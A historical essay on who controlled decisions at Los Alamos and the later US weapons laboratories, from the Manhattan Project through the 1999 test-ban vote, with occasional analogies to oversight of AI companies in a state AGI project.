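DuPont studied plutonium production before it signed its contract, and it made the government bear nearly every risk. The University of California, by contrast, agreed to run Los Alamos, in New Mexico, without knowing what the laboratory would make or which state it was in. The university employed the civilian staff throughout the war but had almost no influence over their work. The government dealt directly with the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and a few senior scientists, who had a great deal of influence over the laboratory's work.

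### A contract for an unknown purpose

In 1942 Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at the university's Berkeley campus, was coordinating research on bomb design at universities across the country. The work was too scattered to manage by letter and train, and by autumn the project's leaders had decided to bring it together in one place. Groves chose Oppenheimer to direct the new laboratory. A colleague quoted in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (Seidel 1992) said that Ernest Lawrence, the Nobel laureate who ran Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, was "appalled". But the committee supervising Groves could not suggest anyone better. The university had no say in who would direct the laboratory.

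Groves also needed an employer for the scientists. Most good physicists already had war work, and as civilians they could choose their jobs. Seidel argues that they would be more comfortable working for a university than for the Army or a company. Groves told the University of California's president, Robert Sproul, that a contract with the university was the best solution to a crucial problem.

Officials picked the University of California before they settled on a site in November 1942, according to the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History Nonscientific Aspects of Los Alamos Project Y* (1973). On 23 January 1943 the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that paid universities for war research, offered the university $150,000 for "certain investigations to be directed by Dr. J. R. Oppenheimer". By then the organisers had chosen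 the site, the main equipment and many of the people, so Seidel suspects the contract was an afterthought.

The university's negotiator was Robert Underhill, the finance officer who served as secretary to its governing board, the Regents. He worried about taking on a project outside California, and the Regents' finance committee told him to investigate the possible liabilities. He agreed to the contract on 20 February at a meeting in a New York hotel. Officials had told him that the laboratory would never have more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year, but it soon outgrew its original plan many times over. The Army's formal contract followed in April, backdated to 1 January. (Seidel dates it to 15 April, while Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History Project Y The Los Alamos Project*, give 20 April.)

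Underhill then had to insure the laboratory. *Insuring the Bomb (1944)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how Underhill got the Army to admit in February 1943 that the site was in New Mexico. In November Lawrence told him privately about the bomb, hoping that he would work faster if he knew how important the project was. Early in 1944 Groves sent Oppenheimer a list of hazards that he could describe to Underhill, including radiation, explosives and toxic uranium compounds. Underhill was still the only senior university official who knew the laboratory's purpose. Sproul, who did not know, got into trouble for speculating in public that the scientists were making a death ray.

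The university hired and paid the civilian staff and bought the supplies. It kept a business officer at Los Alamos. It also opened a purchasing office in Los Angeles to receive goods and send them on, because a spy might have worked out the laboratory's progress from its orders. But no university representative on the site had authority comparable to Oppenheimer's or the military commander's. The university relied on the professors who had gone there to judge whether the work was proper. It did not seek a profit. When an accounting study found that overhead payments on its war research contracts had exceeded the expected costs by $2.5 million, it put half towards pensions and returned the rest.

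### Why Bacher and Rabi objected to an Army laboratory

Groves originally wanted the scientists to serve as Army officers, and Oppenheimer accepted this. On 30 January 1943 he met several physicists at the Biltmore Hotel in New York, including Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, who were developing radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Bacher wanted to know who would be in charge. According to Bacher's recollection in Seidel's *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, Oppenheimer was slow to answer, and the physicists were horrified when he did.

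They expected military control to cause friction and damage morale. They also thought the whole laboratory would have to obey any order Oppenheimer's superiors gave on a scientific question. Oppenheimer reported to James Conant, the president of Harvard and Groves's scientific adviser, that they thought the laboratory would therefore "lose its scientific autonomy". Bacher objected partly because he and Hans Bethe, a Cornell colleague whom Oppenheimer also wanted, had worked with Army officers on radar and thought a military regime would be too inflexible.

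Oppenheimer warned Conant that physicists would stand together. If the government refused their conditions, the project would lose the MIT group, and others who had already agreed to come might reconsider. Like DuPont, these physicists had other important work and could credibly refuse. Researchers at AI companies might have similar leverage over a state project if they could work elsewhere.

Groves and Conant agreed to keep the laboratory civilian until at least the start of 1944, after which its scientific staff would become officers. Bacher accepted a post as head of experimental physics and submitted with his acceptance a resignation effective the day the laboratory became military. Bethe came to lead the theoretical work. Rabi stayed at MIT but served as a consultant. Even with these terms, only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer tried to recruit came to Los Alamos.

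The change to military status never happened, and Seidel reports that Groves did not raise it again. Hawkins and colleagues explain in the official history that the expected difficulties with a civilian organisation did not appear. The physicists' refusal probably mattered too, because by 1944 Groves would have risked losing the head of a division, and perhaps others, if he had pressed for the change.

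### The Groves and Conant letter

Groves and Conant put the compromise in writing on 25 February 1943, in a five-part letter that Oppenheimer could show to recruits (*Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, 1943).

The Los Alamos laboratory was to develop and eventually manufacture "an instrument of war". During the first period, of experimental studies, it would be strictly civilian, with hiring and purchasing under a War Department contract with the University of California. Groves and Conant gave the university no other role. During the second period, of large-scale experiments with dangerous material, the scientists and engineers would be commissioned officers, though no civilian would have to accept a commission.

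On the president's orders, senior officials had put the whole bomb project under a Military Policy Committee. Vannevar Bush, the head of OSRD, chaired the committee, and its other members were General Wilhelm Styer and Admiral William Purnell. Conant, Bush's deputy, attended every meeting. Groves had executive responsibility under the committee. *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (June 1943) describes the same arrangement.

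**The scientific director.** Oppenheimer was to conduct the scientific work to reach the goals "outlined by the Military Policy Committee" at the earliest possible dates, so he could choose the methods. He was also responsible for secrecy among the civilians and their families, and had to keep Groves and Conant informed as far as their work required. Conant would help Oppenheimer decide scientific policy. Groves and Conant did not explicitly name Oppenheimer's superior, but Hawkins and colleagues record that he answered to Groves.

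The Army's commander at Los Alamos reported to Groves, as Oppenheimer did, so neither could give the other orders. The commander was in charge of the soldiers, the civilians' living conditions and the guards, but the guards were to enforce the secrecy precautions that Oppenheimer thought necessary. Hawkins and colleagues regard Oppenheimer's responsibility for security as a guarantee that the Army would not control what the scientists told one another.

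Groves and Conant asked the two men to work closely together but set out no procedure for settling disputes. Friction began immediately. Army engineers supervised the construction, and scientists could not have a shelf moved or a door rehung until the contractor had finished the building as drawn and the Army had accepted it.

Secrecy soon tested the agreement. Groves's usual policy was compartmentalisation, or telling people only what they needed for their own task. Oppenheimer's deputy, Edward Condon, resigned over it in April 1943, complaining that Oppenheimer had to do a very difficult job "with three hands tied" behind his back. The following month Oppenheimer started a weekly colloquium at which the staff discussed the whole problem of building the bomb. Groves called the colloquium a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood why secrecy mattered would keep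 it better. Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart* reports that Groves let the meetings continue but barred discussion of work at other laboratories and of production schedules.

Oppenheimer shared his authority with his senior staff. He set up a governing board, made up mainly of division leaders, to advise him, and it gradually began to make policy.

### From the plutonium gun to implosion

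A chain reaction can grow only in a large enough piece of uranium-235 or plutonium, called a critical mass. The laboratory first planned to assemble this mass in a bomb with a gun that fired one piece into another. The pieces had to come together very quickly, because if a stray neutron started the reaction too early, the material would heat up, expand and blow itself apart with little effect.

Los Alamos intended to use the gun for both materials. The chemists knew that traces of light elements in plutonium could release stray neutrons, so they aimed to keep these impurities below one part per million. But some plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240 in a reactor, and plutonium-240 can split without being struck, which also releases neutrons. Chemical purification could not remove it. In the summer of 1944 the scientists examined plutonium from the pilot reactor at Clinton and confirmed that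 it contained plutonium-240, which meant that a gun could not bring the pieces together fast enough.

The alternative was implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction. Seth Neddermeyer, a Los Alamos physicist, had proposed it in April 1943, and the laboratory had let him pursue it at low priority. Later that year the mathematician John von Neumann suggested using more explosive for a faster squeeze, and Bethe and the physicist Edward Teller pointed out that compressing the plutonium would make the explosion more efficient. Neddermeyer's small effort was useful in much the same way as DuPont's spare reactor channels, because it gave the laboratory something to build on when the main plan failed for an unexpected reason.

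Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in August 1944 and assigned implosion, once the work of one small group, to two new divisions, one for the physics of the bomb and one for explosives. Rabi and Enrico Fermi, the physicist who had led the first chain reaction, joined a Technical Board that helped Oppenheimer set policy, and a "Cowpuncher Committee" kept the implosion work moving.

The explosives were a serious problem because detonating a charge at several points at once made the blast waves collide and drive the metal into jets. The chemist George Kistiakowsky and the physicist James Tuck suggested explosive "lenses", which combined faster and slower explosives so that the waves merged into one that closed evenly on the centre. The scientists also had to design a device that released neutrons at the moment of greatest compression.

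Groves also took part in the laboratory's technical decisions. In April 1943 he appointed a review committee under Warren Lewis, who had also led the earlier review of DuPont's assignment. At its recommendation, Los Alamos took on weapons engineering and the purification of plutonium. By February 1945 Groves and members of the Technical Board had frozen the implosion design so that the laboratory could test a bomb in July. But he relied on the scientists to tell him what was possible. In an April memorandum, *Atomic Fission Bombs*, Groves (1945) explained that spontaneous neutrons ruled out a plutonium gun and that implosion, though harder, would probably prove the better method for both uranium and plutonium. Hanford's plutonium could therefore be used in the war only if implosion worked. The test succeeded on 16 July.

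The university had no part in the August 1944 reorganisation. In March, Underhill had told Oppenheimer to plan a "tapering off" of the whole project.

### Who was heard on using the bomb

The Military Policy Committee controlled the project on the president's behalf, and neither Oppenheimer nor the university had a seat on it. In May 1945, with President Truman's approval, Secretary of War Henry Stimson created the Interim Committee to advise on wartime controls, publicity and postwar policy for atomic energy. It also considered how to use the bomb. Its members included Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, several officials, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman. An advisory Scientific Panel consisted of Oppenheimer and Lawrence from the University of California, and Fermi and Arthur Compton, who had worked together in Chicago. Oppenheimer and Lawrence served because of their work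 on the project, not as representatives of the university.

The committee discussed the bomb with the panel on 31 May. Over lunch Lawrence raised the idea of demonstrating the weapon first, and the others rejected it, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. On 1 June the committee met four industrialists, including Walter Carpenter of DuPont. They were advisers without a vote. The committee agreed that day that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

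Arthur Compton thought it had seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the start that the government would use the bomb. Groves later claimed that the Interim Committee existed "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show that the War Department had not decided alone. Both remarks appear in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). Groves had little reason to play up the committee's importance, but the order of events supports him. On 10 May, three weeks before the committee made its recommendation, a Target Committee that Groves had set up proposed five Japanese targets. Its members included von Neumann and the physicist William Penney, who worked on the height of the explosion and the damage it would do.

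The scientists who objected were mostly at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Arthur Compton told the staff about the Interim Committee on 2 June. Nine days later, a group of seven led by the physicist James Franck sent the government a report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium ore could protect the American lead for more than a few years. Other countries might overcome it in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten. A larger stock of bombs would not make the country safe, because an attacker could strike first without warning. Safety would require an international agreement with real inspection, and other countries would be slow to trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and then suddenly used it.

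Franck and colleagues therefore proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. Under their proposal, the United States could still use the bomb on Japan afterwards if those countries and the American public approved. They also argued that early use would be unwise even if no agreement was possible, because it would start an arms race before the United States had built up its stock.

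On 16 June the Scientific Panel replied to the committee's request for advice in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel acknowledged that some scientists wanted a purely technical demonstration, but it could suggest none likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It passed on the Chicago scientists' fear about future negotiations but did not mention the argument for delaying an arms race. Although it had just advised on military use, it disclaimed any special competence in political or military questions. Its advice to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand, and to invite suggestions for cooperation, had much less effect. Truman only hinted at the weapon at the Potsdam conference in July.

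Leo Szilard, a physicist in Franck's group, then tried to reach the president directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Szilard had also sought support at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked Teller out of circulating a petition there. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls".

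Szilard gave his petition to Arthur Compton, and it reached Groves through his deputy, Kenneth Nichols. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that Groves held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Groves had meanwhile been looking for evidence against Szilard, and on 4 July he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask about Szilard. That day a British field marshal told the Combined Policy Committee (1945), which coordinated Allied atomic work, that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan.

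No surviving document shows that the Chicago scientists' objections changed the decision. They had no official way to reach the president except through the people whose plans they opposed, and secrecy prevented them from appealing to the public. Franck and his colleagues wrote in their report that the decision should not be left "to military tacticians alone", but a military censor substituted a milder phrase about military tactics. Staff at an AI company can now object in public to how a government uses their models, but they would lose much of that freedom if the government classified their work.

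It is harder to tell whether the Scientific Panel had any effect, because its members supported what the committee had already recommended. Nobody knows whether a united objection from them would have stopped the plan. Parts of the plan could still change, since Stimson removed Kyoto from the target list because of its cultural importance. But as secretary of war, he could do that without persuading anyone at Los Alamos.

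### The five decisions at Los Alamos

| Decision | The university | The director and senior scientists | The government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | No part | Lawrence and others pressed for a faster bomb programme in 1941 | Roosevelt approved the programme, and the Military Policy Committee set the goals |
| Technical route | No part | Found the flaw in the plutonium gun and developed implosion | Groves widened the laboratory's mission and helped to freeze the design |
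| Pace and stopping point | Expected to leave after the war | Worked to the government's deadlines | Matched the schedule to the supply of uranium and plutonium |
| Use | No part | Four advised, and objectors in Chicago had no visible effect | Truman decided |
| Operator | Accepted without knowing the purpose | Oppenheimer and Lawrence urged the university to accept | Groves and his colleagues chose the university |

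The scientists had more influence over starting the project than over stopping it. Franck and colleagues wrote that the compelling reason for building the bomb so fast had been fear that Germany would get one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the laboratory kept to its July deadline, and the government turned its attention to Japan. Oppenheimer's responsibilities under the 1943 letter did not include deciding whether the original reason still held.

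Seidel judged that the university's role remained nominal after the war because it supplied staff and handled purchasing but did not meaningfully direct the work. Groves appointed Oppenheimer's successor without consulting the university. In 1946 Sproul wrote that he would be very happy to "get rid of bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico", but he also wanted to keep Lawrence close to atomic research. The new Atomic Energy Commission pressed the university to stay, and Lawrence wanted the commission to pay for his next particle accelerator, the Bevatron. By early 1948 he had helped persuade the university to continue, and he got the accelerator. The university ran Los Alamos on its own until 2006.

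## How the weapons laboratories influenced nuclear policy, 1946 to 1999

During the war, scientists at Los Alamos chose how to build the bomb but had little say in why or whether to use it. They had more opportunity to press their views in peacetime, when officials had to decide which weapons to develop and whether to keep testing them. The people who knew most about these questions worked at laboratories whose budgets depended on the decisions.

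### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Scientists from the wartime laboratories won an early political victory over the control of atomic energy. In late 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running it. Staff at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Chicago formed associations to oppose the bill, and these became the Federation of American Scientists. Congress instead passed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946.

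The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put five civilians, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, in charge of the new Atomic Energy Commission. The commission took over the laboratories and plants at the start of 1947 and hired the contractors that ran them. It could make bombs only with the president's approval, which it had to obtain at least once a year. The Act also set up a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians to give scientific advice, a Military Liaison Committee to represent the armed services, and a Joint Committee of Congress to supervise the commission.

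Laboratory staff formally answered to their operator, which answered to the Atomic Energy Commission. But scientists who failed to persuade the commission could appeal to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or to the armed services, and Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence appealed to both.

### The hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, started an argument over the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses the heat and pressure of an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms, and its designers can increase its power by adding deuterium, a fairly cheap, heavy form of hydrogen. Teller had been working on the idea since the war and wanted an all-out programme. So did Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez, whose laboratory the commission funded. In October the two went to Washington to win over members of the Joint Committee.

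The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to start an all-out effort. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe, but he had written to Oppenheimer that, with regret, he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

None of the eight supported a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but its members objected mainly to the weapon itself. It would probably be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and nobody could use it on military targets alone. The government also could not find out whether the weapon was possible before deciding whether to build it, because only a full test would show whether a design worked.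 The committee did urge the commission to expand production of uranium and plutonium and to put more effort into atomic weapons for the battlefield.

On October 30, 1949, six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee advised that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb. They thought American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with even if the Soviet Union built one. One of the six, Oliver Buckley, was president of AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two days later AT&T took over Sandia, which went on to engineer parts of hydrogen bombs. Two other members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

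The commissioners split three to two against the programme. They told Truman, in a memorandum reproduced in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". Truman asked a committee made up of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, and the secretaries of state and defense to advise him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted the bomb, and so did McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee. The scientific advisers met again in December, and none changed his mind. On 31 January 1950, after a meeting that lasted a few minutes, Truman announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb.

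Truman had rejected his official scientific advice and backed the hydrogen bomb, as Teller and Lawrence wanted. Their lobbying brought the question to Congress quickly, but it probably did not decide the outcome. Herbert York, a Berkeley physicist who later ran Livermore, described the background in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*: a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Berlin blockade and Communist victories in China. These events and the Soviet atomic test gave Truman strong reasons to go ahead whatever the scientists told him.

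The original hydrogen bomb design did not work. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that did, and the advisory committee dropped its resistance. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the new design was so attractive technically that nobody could argue against it. He was speaking at a hearing on whether he was a security risk, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges. The commission withdrew his clearance, formally because of his character and associations, but other advisers could see that they might be punished for unwelcome advice.

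### A second laboratory at Livermore

Teller thought Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb, and he left in late 1951 to campaign for a second weapons laboratory. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, opposed the idea. The General Advisory Committee also advised against it because a new laboratory would compete with Los Alamos for a small number of experienced people. Gordon Dean, who now chaired the commission, agreed.

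Teller then went to the Air Force, which wanted hydrogen bombs for its aircraft. Its leaders argued in the Pentagon for a second weapons laboratory and considered paying for one of their own, which would have broken the commission's monopoly on weapons design. In Congress, McMahon and his staff also pressed for a second laboratory. Lawrence offered a disused naval air station at Livermore, near Berkeley, where his own laboratory already had a project. The commission gave in during the summer of 1952, and Livermore opened that September under York, who was 30.

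Two months later Los Alamos set off the first full-scale hydrogen device, which undercut the complaint that the laboratory was too slow. Livermore's first two nuclear tests, in 1953, both fizzled. The commission kept the laboratory open anyway, and within a few years Livermore was designing the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile.

The government now had two sets of designers who could check each other's work, but both laboratories needed enough work to keep their staff. In 1978 Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, visited both for the FAS Public Interest Report (1978). He found the competition intense, and managers told him that losing a contract to the other laboratory meant cutting staff. Harold Agnew, then the director of Los Alamos, had drawn a graph suggesting that a design that reached the stockpile cost three times as much at Livermore. The head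 of Livermore's weapons programme replied that the graph only reflected Los Alamos's earlier start. The University of California operated both laboratories, so it kept the work whichever one won. A government that hired two AI companies for an AGI project would also get a second technical opinion, but both companies would have reasons to ask for more work.

### Carter's test ban

Weapons designers relied on underground explosions to check their work, so a ban on nuclear tests threatened the laboratories more than a decision about any one weapon would. On 20 May 1978 President Carter decided to seek a five-year ban on all tests in negotiations with the Soviet Union and Britain.

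Agnew and Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, opposed a ban. They argued that without tests the country would lose confidence that its weapons still worked. But in an April letter to Congressman Jack Kemp, Agnew wrote that his most significant reason to continue testing was to keep the ability to design weapons. He also conceded that, with ample money, unrestricted materials and enough non-nuclear testing, the stockpile could be maintained as it was for at least ten years, twice the length of Carter's ban. Stone's federation, which favoured a ban, published parts of the letter. It also reported that Bradbury, who had retired in 1970 after 25 years as director, supported a ban and thought reliability could be handled in other ways.

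The directors' views reached Carter partly through the Joint Chiefs. Stone reported that Livermore had apparently felt obliged to tell the Chiefs that it would resist a ban they were ready to accept. At a White House meeting in May, General David Jones said that the Chiefs opposed a ban partly because the directors could not maintain adequate confidence in the weapons without testing. The National Security Council's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* (1978) records that he then acknowledged the directors had been commenting on a ban of indefinite length. Officials agreed to ask the directors about a fixed-term ban.

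The directors also met Carter for almost two hours. James Schlesinger, the secretary of energy, arranged the meeting. His department had inherited the laboratories, and he too had doubts about the ban. Agnew later told the interviewer Barb Mulkin, in *The View from San Diego*, that he and Batzel had "turned Carter around" and that the president had dropped his plan to introduce the treaty.

Government records show a smaller change. On 12 June Schlesinger argued that if Carter would not allow kiloton-sized tests, the important question was whether the ban would last three years or five (*Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*). Soon afterwards Carter wrote "ok" on a draft directive from his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski (*Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*). Under the directive, the treaty would now last three years, and Carter would tell the Senate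 that he intended to resume testing afterwards unless studies showed that it was unnecessary. The directive also allowed experiments with yields equivalent to less than a hundred pounds of explosive.

Supporters of a test ban also had access to Carter. Documents at the National Security Archive show that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the arms control director, Paul Warnke, wrote to him in July in favour of a ban. In August Bradbury and two other experienced weapons scientists, Richard Garwin and Carson Mark, told him that the stockpile could stay reliable without tests.

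The negotiations ended in 1980 without a treaty. The directors helped weaken what Carter was willing to propose, but there were other obstacles. Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests* lists doubts about whether the Senate would ratify a treaty, vigorous lobbying, and a shift in the debate from detecting Soviet cheating to the reliability of American weapons. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 then ended most arms control with Moscow.

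### Livermore's X-ray laser

A few years later Livermore's own staff disagreed about what to tell the government. Its designers were trying to use a nuclear explosion to power a laser that would fire X-ray beams at enemy missiles. The work became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that President Reagan launched in 1983. Every full experiment needed an underground nuclear test.

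Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for Livermore's X-ray laser, thought that Edward Teller and a colleague, Lowell Wood, were overselling it. Teller no longer held a management post at Livermore, but he could write to the White House and expect an answer. In December 1983 he told Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze and the national security adviser Robert McFarlane about a much brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that one device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Nobody had tested Super-Excalibur, which was mainly a theory.

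Woodruff drafted letters to correct both accounts. In the one to Nitze, he called a weapon like that "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel preferred that Woodruff not send them, and he didn't. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), Batzel said that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". Batzel also objected that the letter to Nitze discussed funding, which should go through the Department of Energy. Woodruff met Keyworth briefly and spent about two hours with Nitze, but left Nitze nothing in writing. He never put his case to McFarlane or to the CIA director, William Casey, whom Wood briefed in April 1985. Woodruff resigned his post that October.

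GAO found that Livermore's official reports, including some of Woodruff's, had made claims similar to many of Teller's. In a January 1984 memorandum, Woodruff himself described two of the three measurements as being in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The Livermore scientists whom GAO interviewed disagreed about who was right in the dispute.

But GAO took Livermore's official account as its standard and did not check whether either side's statements were correct. Its finding could mean that Teller had exaggerated little, or that the whole laboratory was too optimistic. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Wood's CIA briefing relied on test results that Livermore later found to be wrong. In February 1986 Batzel told a House committee that no data supported the claim about the desk-sized device, and that year GAO had described the laser as a research programme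 with "many unresolved issues". The United States never built an X-ray laser weapon.

The Department of Energy asked George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore, to investigate. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals. Foster reported that the officials who heard them did not feel misled. Dacey thought Batzel had been entitled to keep Woodruff's objections off paper, but conceded that including them would have made the record more complete. Congressman Pete Stark demanded that GAO retract its report as "misleading, and biased", but GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

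The University of California became involved only afterward, when Woodruff filed a grievance in April 1987 alleging that Batzel had punished him for resigning. The university then asked Livermore to write a policy distinguishing the laboratory's official position from its scientists' personal opinions. Until then, readers in Washington had received both the official account and a famous scientist's more hopeful letters, and had to work out for themselves how much weight to give each.

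### Stewardship and the treaty vote of 1999

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium. President Clinton then had to decide whether to support a permanent treaty and whether to insist that it allow small tests. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, described the debate in the Nuclear Museum's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, recorded in 2001.

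In spring 1995 the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia briefed military and energy officials in Omaha on what they could learn from nuclear tests of different sizes. They said one-kiloton tests would do most of what they needed, and smaller tests would do less. Los Alamos also valued tiny "hydronuclear" experiments, with yields equal to about four pounds of explosive, because similar ones had revealed safety problems around 1960. Livermore thought them less important. Siegfried Hecker, the Los Alamos director, recalled that most people at the meeting favoured limiting tests to a few hundred tons.

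General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later asked the laboratory directors whether they had to test to keep the existing weapons safe and reliable. Hecker replied that he could not say tests were essential, but could not promise the weapons would stay reliable without them. He believed that Shalikashvili would have recommended testing if the directors had called it essential. In August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, however small.

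The decision came with a large programme for the laboratories, called stockpile stewardship. They would use supercomputers, experiments without a nuclear explosion and close inspection of ageing weapons in place of nuclear tests. They had to build these tools before the last people with testing experience retired. Victor Reis, the energy official in charge, took the directors to Congress and the White House budget office to argue for the money. Hecker preferred this programme to a few tests a year without it, because he thought it would attract better scientists. He supported Clinton's decision but asked officials not to present him as an advocate of the treaty. Some people in the military establishment thought he had sold out.

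When the Senate took up the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999, its Armed Services Committee questioned the directors of the three weapons laboratories on the 7th. All three worked for contractors, and Lockheed Martin now ran Sandia. Livermore's director, Bruce Tarter, said in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1999) that the stewardship programme had an "excellent chance" of success if it was strongly supported, but that Congress had funded it below the requested level every year. John Browne of Los Alamos, in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* (1999), was also confident if the money came, but he listed budget shortfalls, growing workloads and new faults in the weapons that reduced his confidence each year. Some of those faults would probably have led to a nuclear test in earlier years, but the laboratories had resolved them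 without one.

A government news service, USIA (1999), described all three laboratory directors as "cautiously optimistic" about stewardship. In Hecker's account of the hearing, however, Sandia's Paul Robinson essentially called the treaty a bad idea, and the other two did not distance themselves from him. Opponents could therefore claim that the directors did not support the treaty.

The Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty on 13 October, and ratification needed 67 votes in favour. The Congressional Research Service (2001) reported that once the leaders had scheduled the vote, it quickly became clear that the treaty was far short of the support it needed, and many senators on both sides wanted a postponement. The testimony gave opponents a useful argument, but it is unlikely to have turned 19 senators against the treaty in less than a week.

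### The annual assessment

In 1995, Hecker worried that a later director who lost confidence in a weapon would find it very hard to go to the president uninvited and say that the country must either test the weapon or retire it. He credited Shalikashvili with the solution of asking the directors every year whether they still had confidence in the weapons. Clinton adopted the practice, and Congress made it law in December 2002.

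Under the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, the director of each weapons laboratory must assess every type of weapon the laboratory is responsible for. Experts from the other two laboratories form a "red team" to challenge the work. By 1 December the director must report whether any underground test is necessary and, if so, name the test and explain why no alternative would suffice. The director must also report anything that makes an accurate assessment difficult. The secretaries of energy and defense may add comments, but they must pass each report to the president "without change" by 1 February. The president must send the reports to Congress by 15 March. If the president does not, the directors brief the congressional defense committees themselves.

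Congress had already passed a law in 1997 that barred the president's representatives from acting against a laboratory director for presenting "individual views" on the stockpile to the president or Congress. Lawmakers have since reworded the law, whose history appears in the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability*. Neither version would have helped Woodruff much, because both protect directors, and his own director stopped his letters.

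The assessment gives a contractor's employee a guaranteed hearing but no power to order or prevent a test. A director who has doubts must either report them or sign a reassuring document, which makes silence harder to excuse. But the reports are classified, so outside scientists cannot check them, and every red team comes from the same three laboratories. The conclusion of the assessments is still that the country does not need to resume testing.

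### Were the laboratories lobbying for themselves?

Critics argued that the laboratories opposed a test ban to protect their own jobs. The people who judged whether old weapons still worked were also designing new ones, as Physics Today (1983) pointed out, so their technical advice could easily serve their careers. About 6,000 of the 20,000 people in Los Alamos worked at the laboratory when Agnew was fighting Carter's ban. Agnew said people believed laboratory directors because they had nothing personal to gain, which was true of profit but much less true of budgets and staff.

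Hecker's conduct in 1995 does not settle the matter, because the test ban he accepted came with a large new research programme. But he thought a director should advise only on whether the weapons would work, since the president could hear about the politics of a ban from many other people. Agnew had not drawn this distinction, and his objections to a ban extended to the state of arms negotiations with Moscow.

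Defenders of the laboratories reply that officials needed frank advice from people who had built the weapons, and that presidents remained free to reject it. Truman overruled a committee that included some of the country's most distinguished physicists, and Clinton rejected such advice when he banned even the smallest tests.

The critics are right about the laboratories' incentives, but officials had the final say, as the defenders argue. How well officials used that authority depended on whether they had other experts to consult and asked precise questions. Truman heard from scientists on both sides. Shalikashvili asked whether tests were absolutely necessary and got a useful answer, whereas the Joint Chiefs in 1978 relied on an answer about a permanent ban when Carter wanted a temporary one. Independent experts were scarce. Foster, who had investigated Woodruff's complaint, was also a witness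 at the 1999 hearing, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Witnesses* (1999). A government that asked an AI company whether it was safe to keep training a model might find even fewer outsiders who knew the system well enough to challenge its answer.

### The five decisions after 1945

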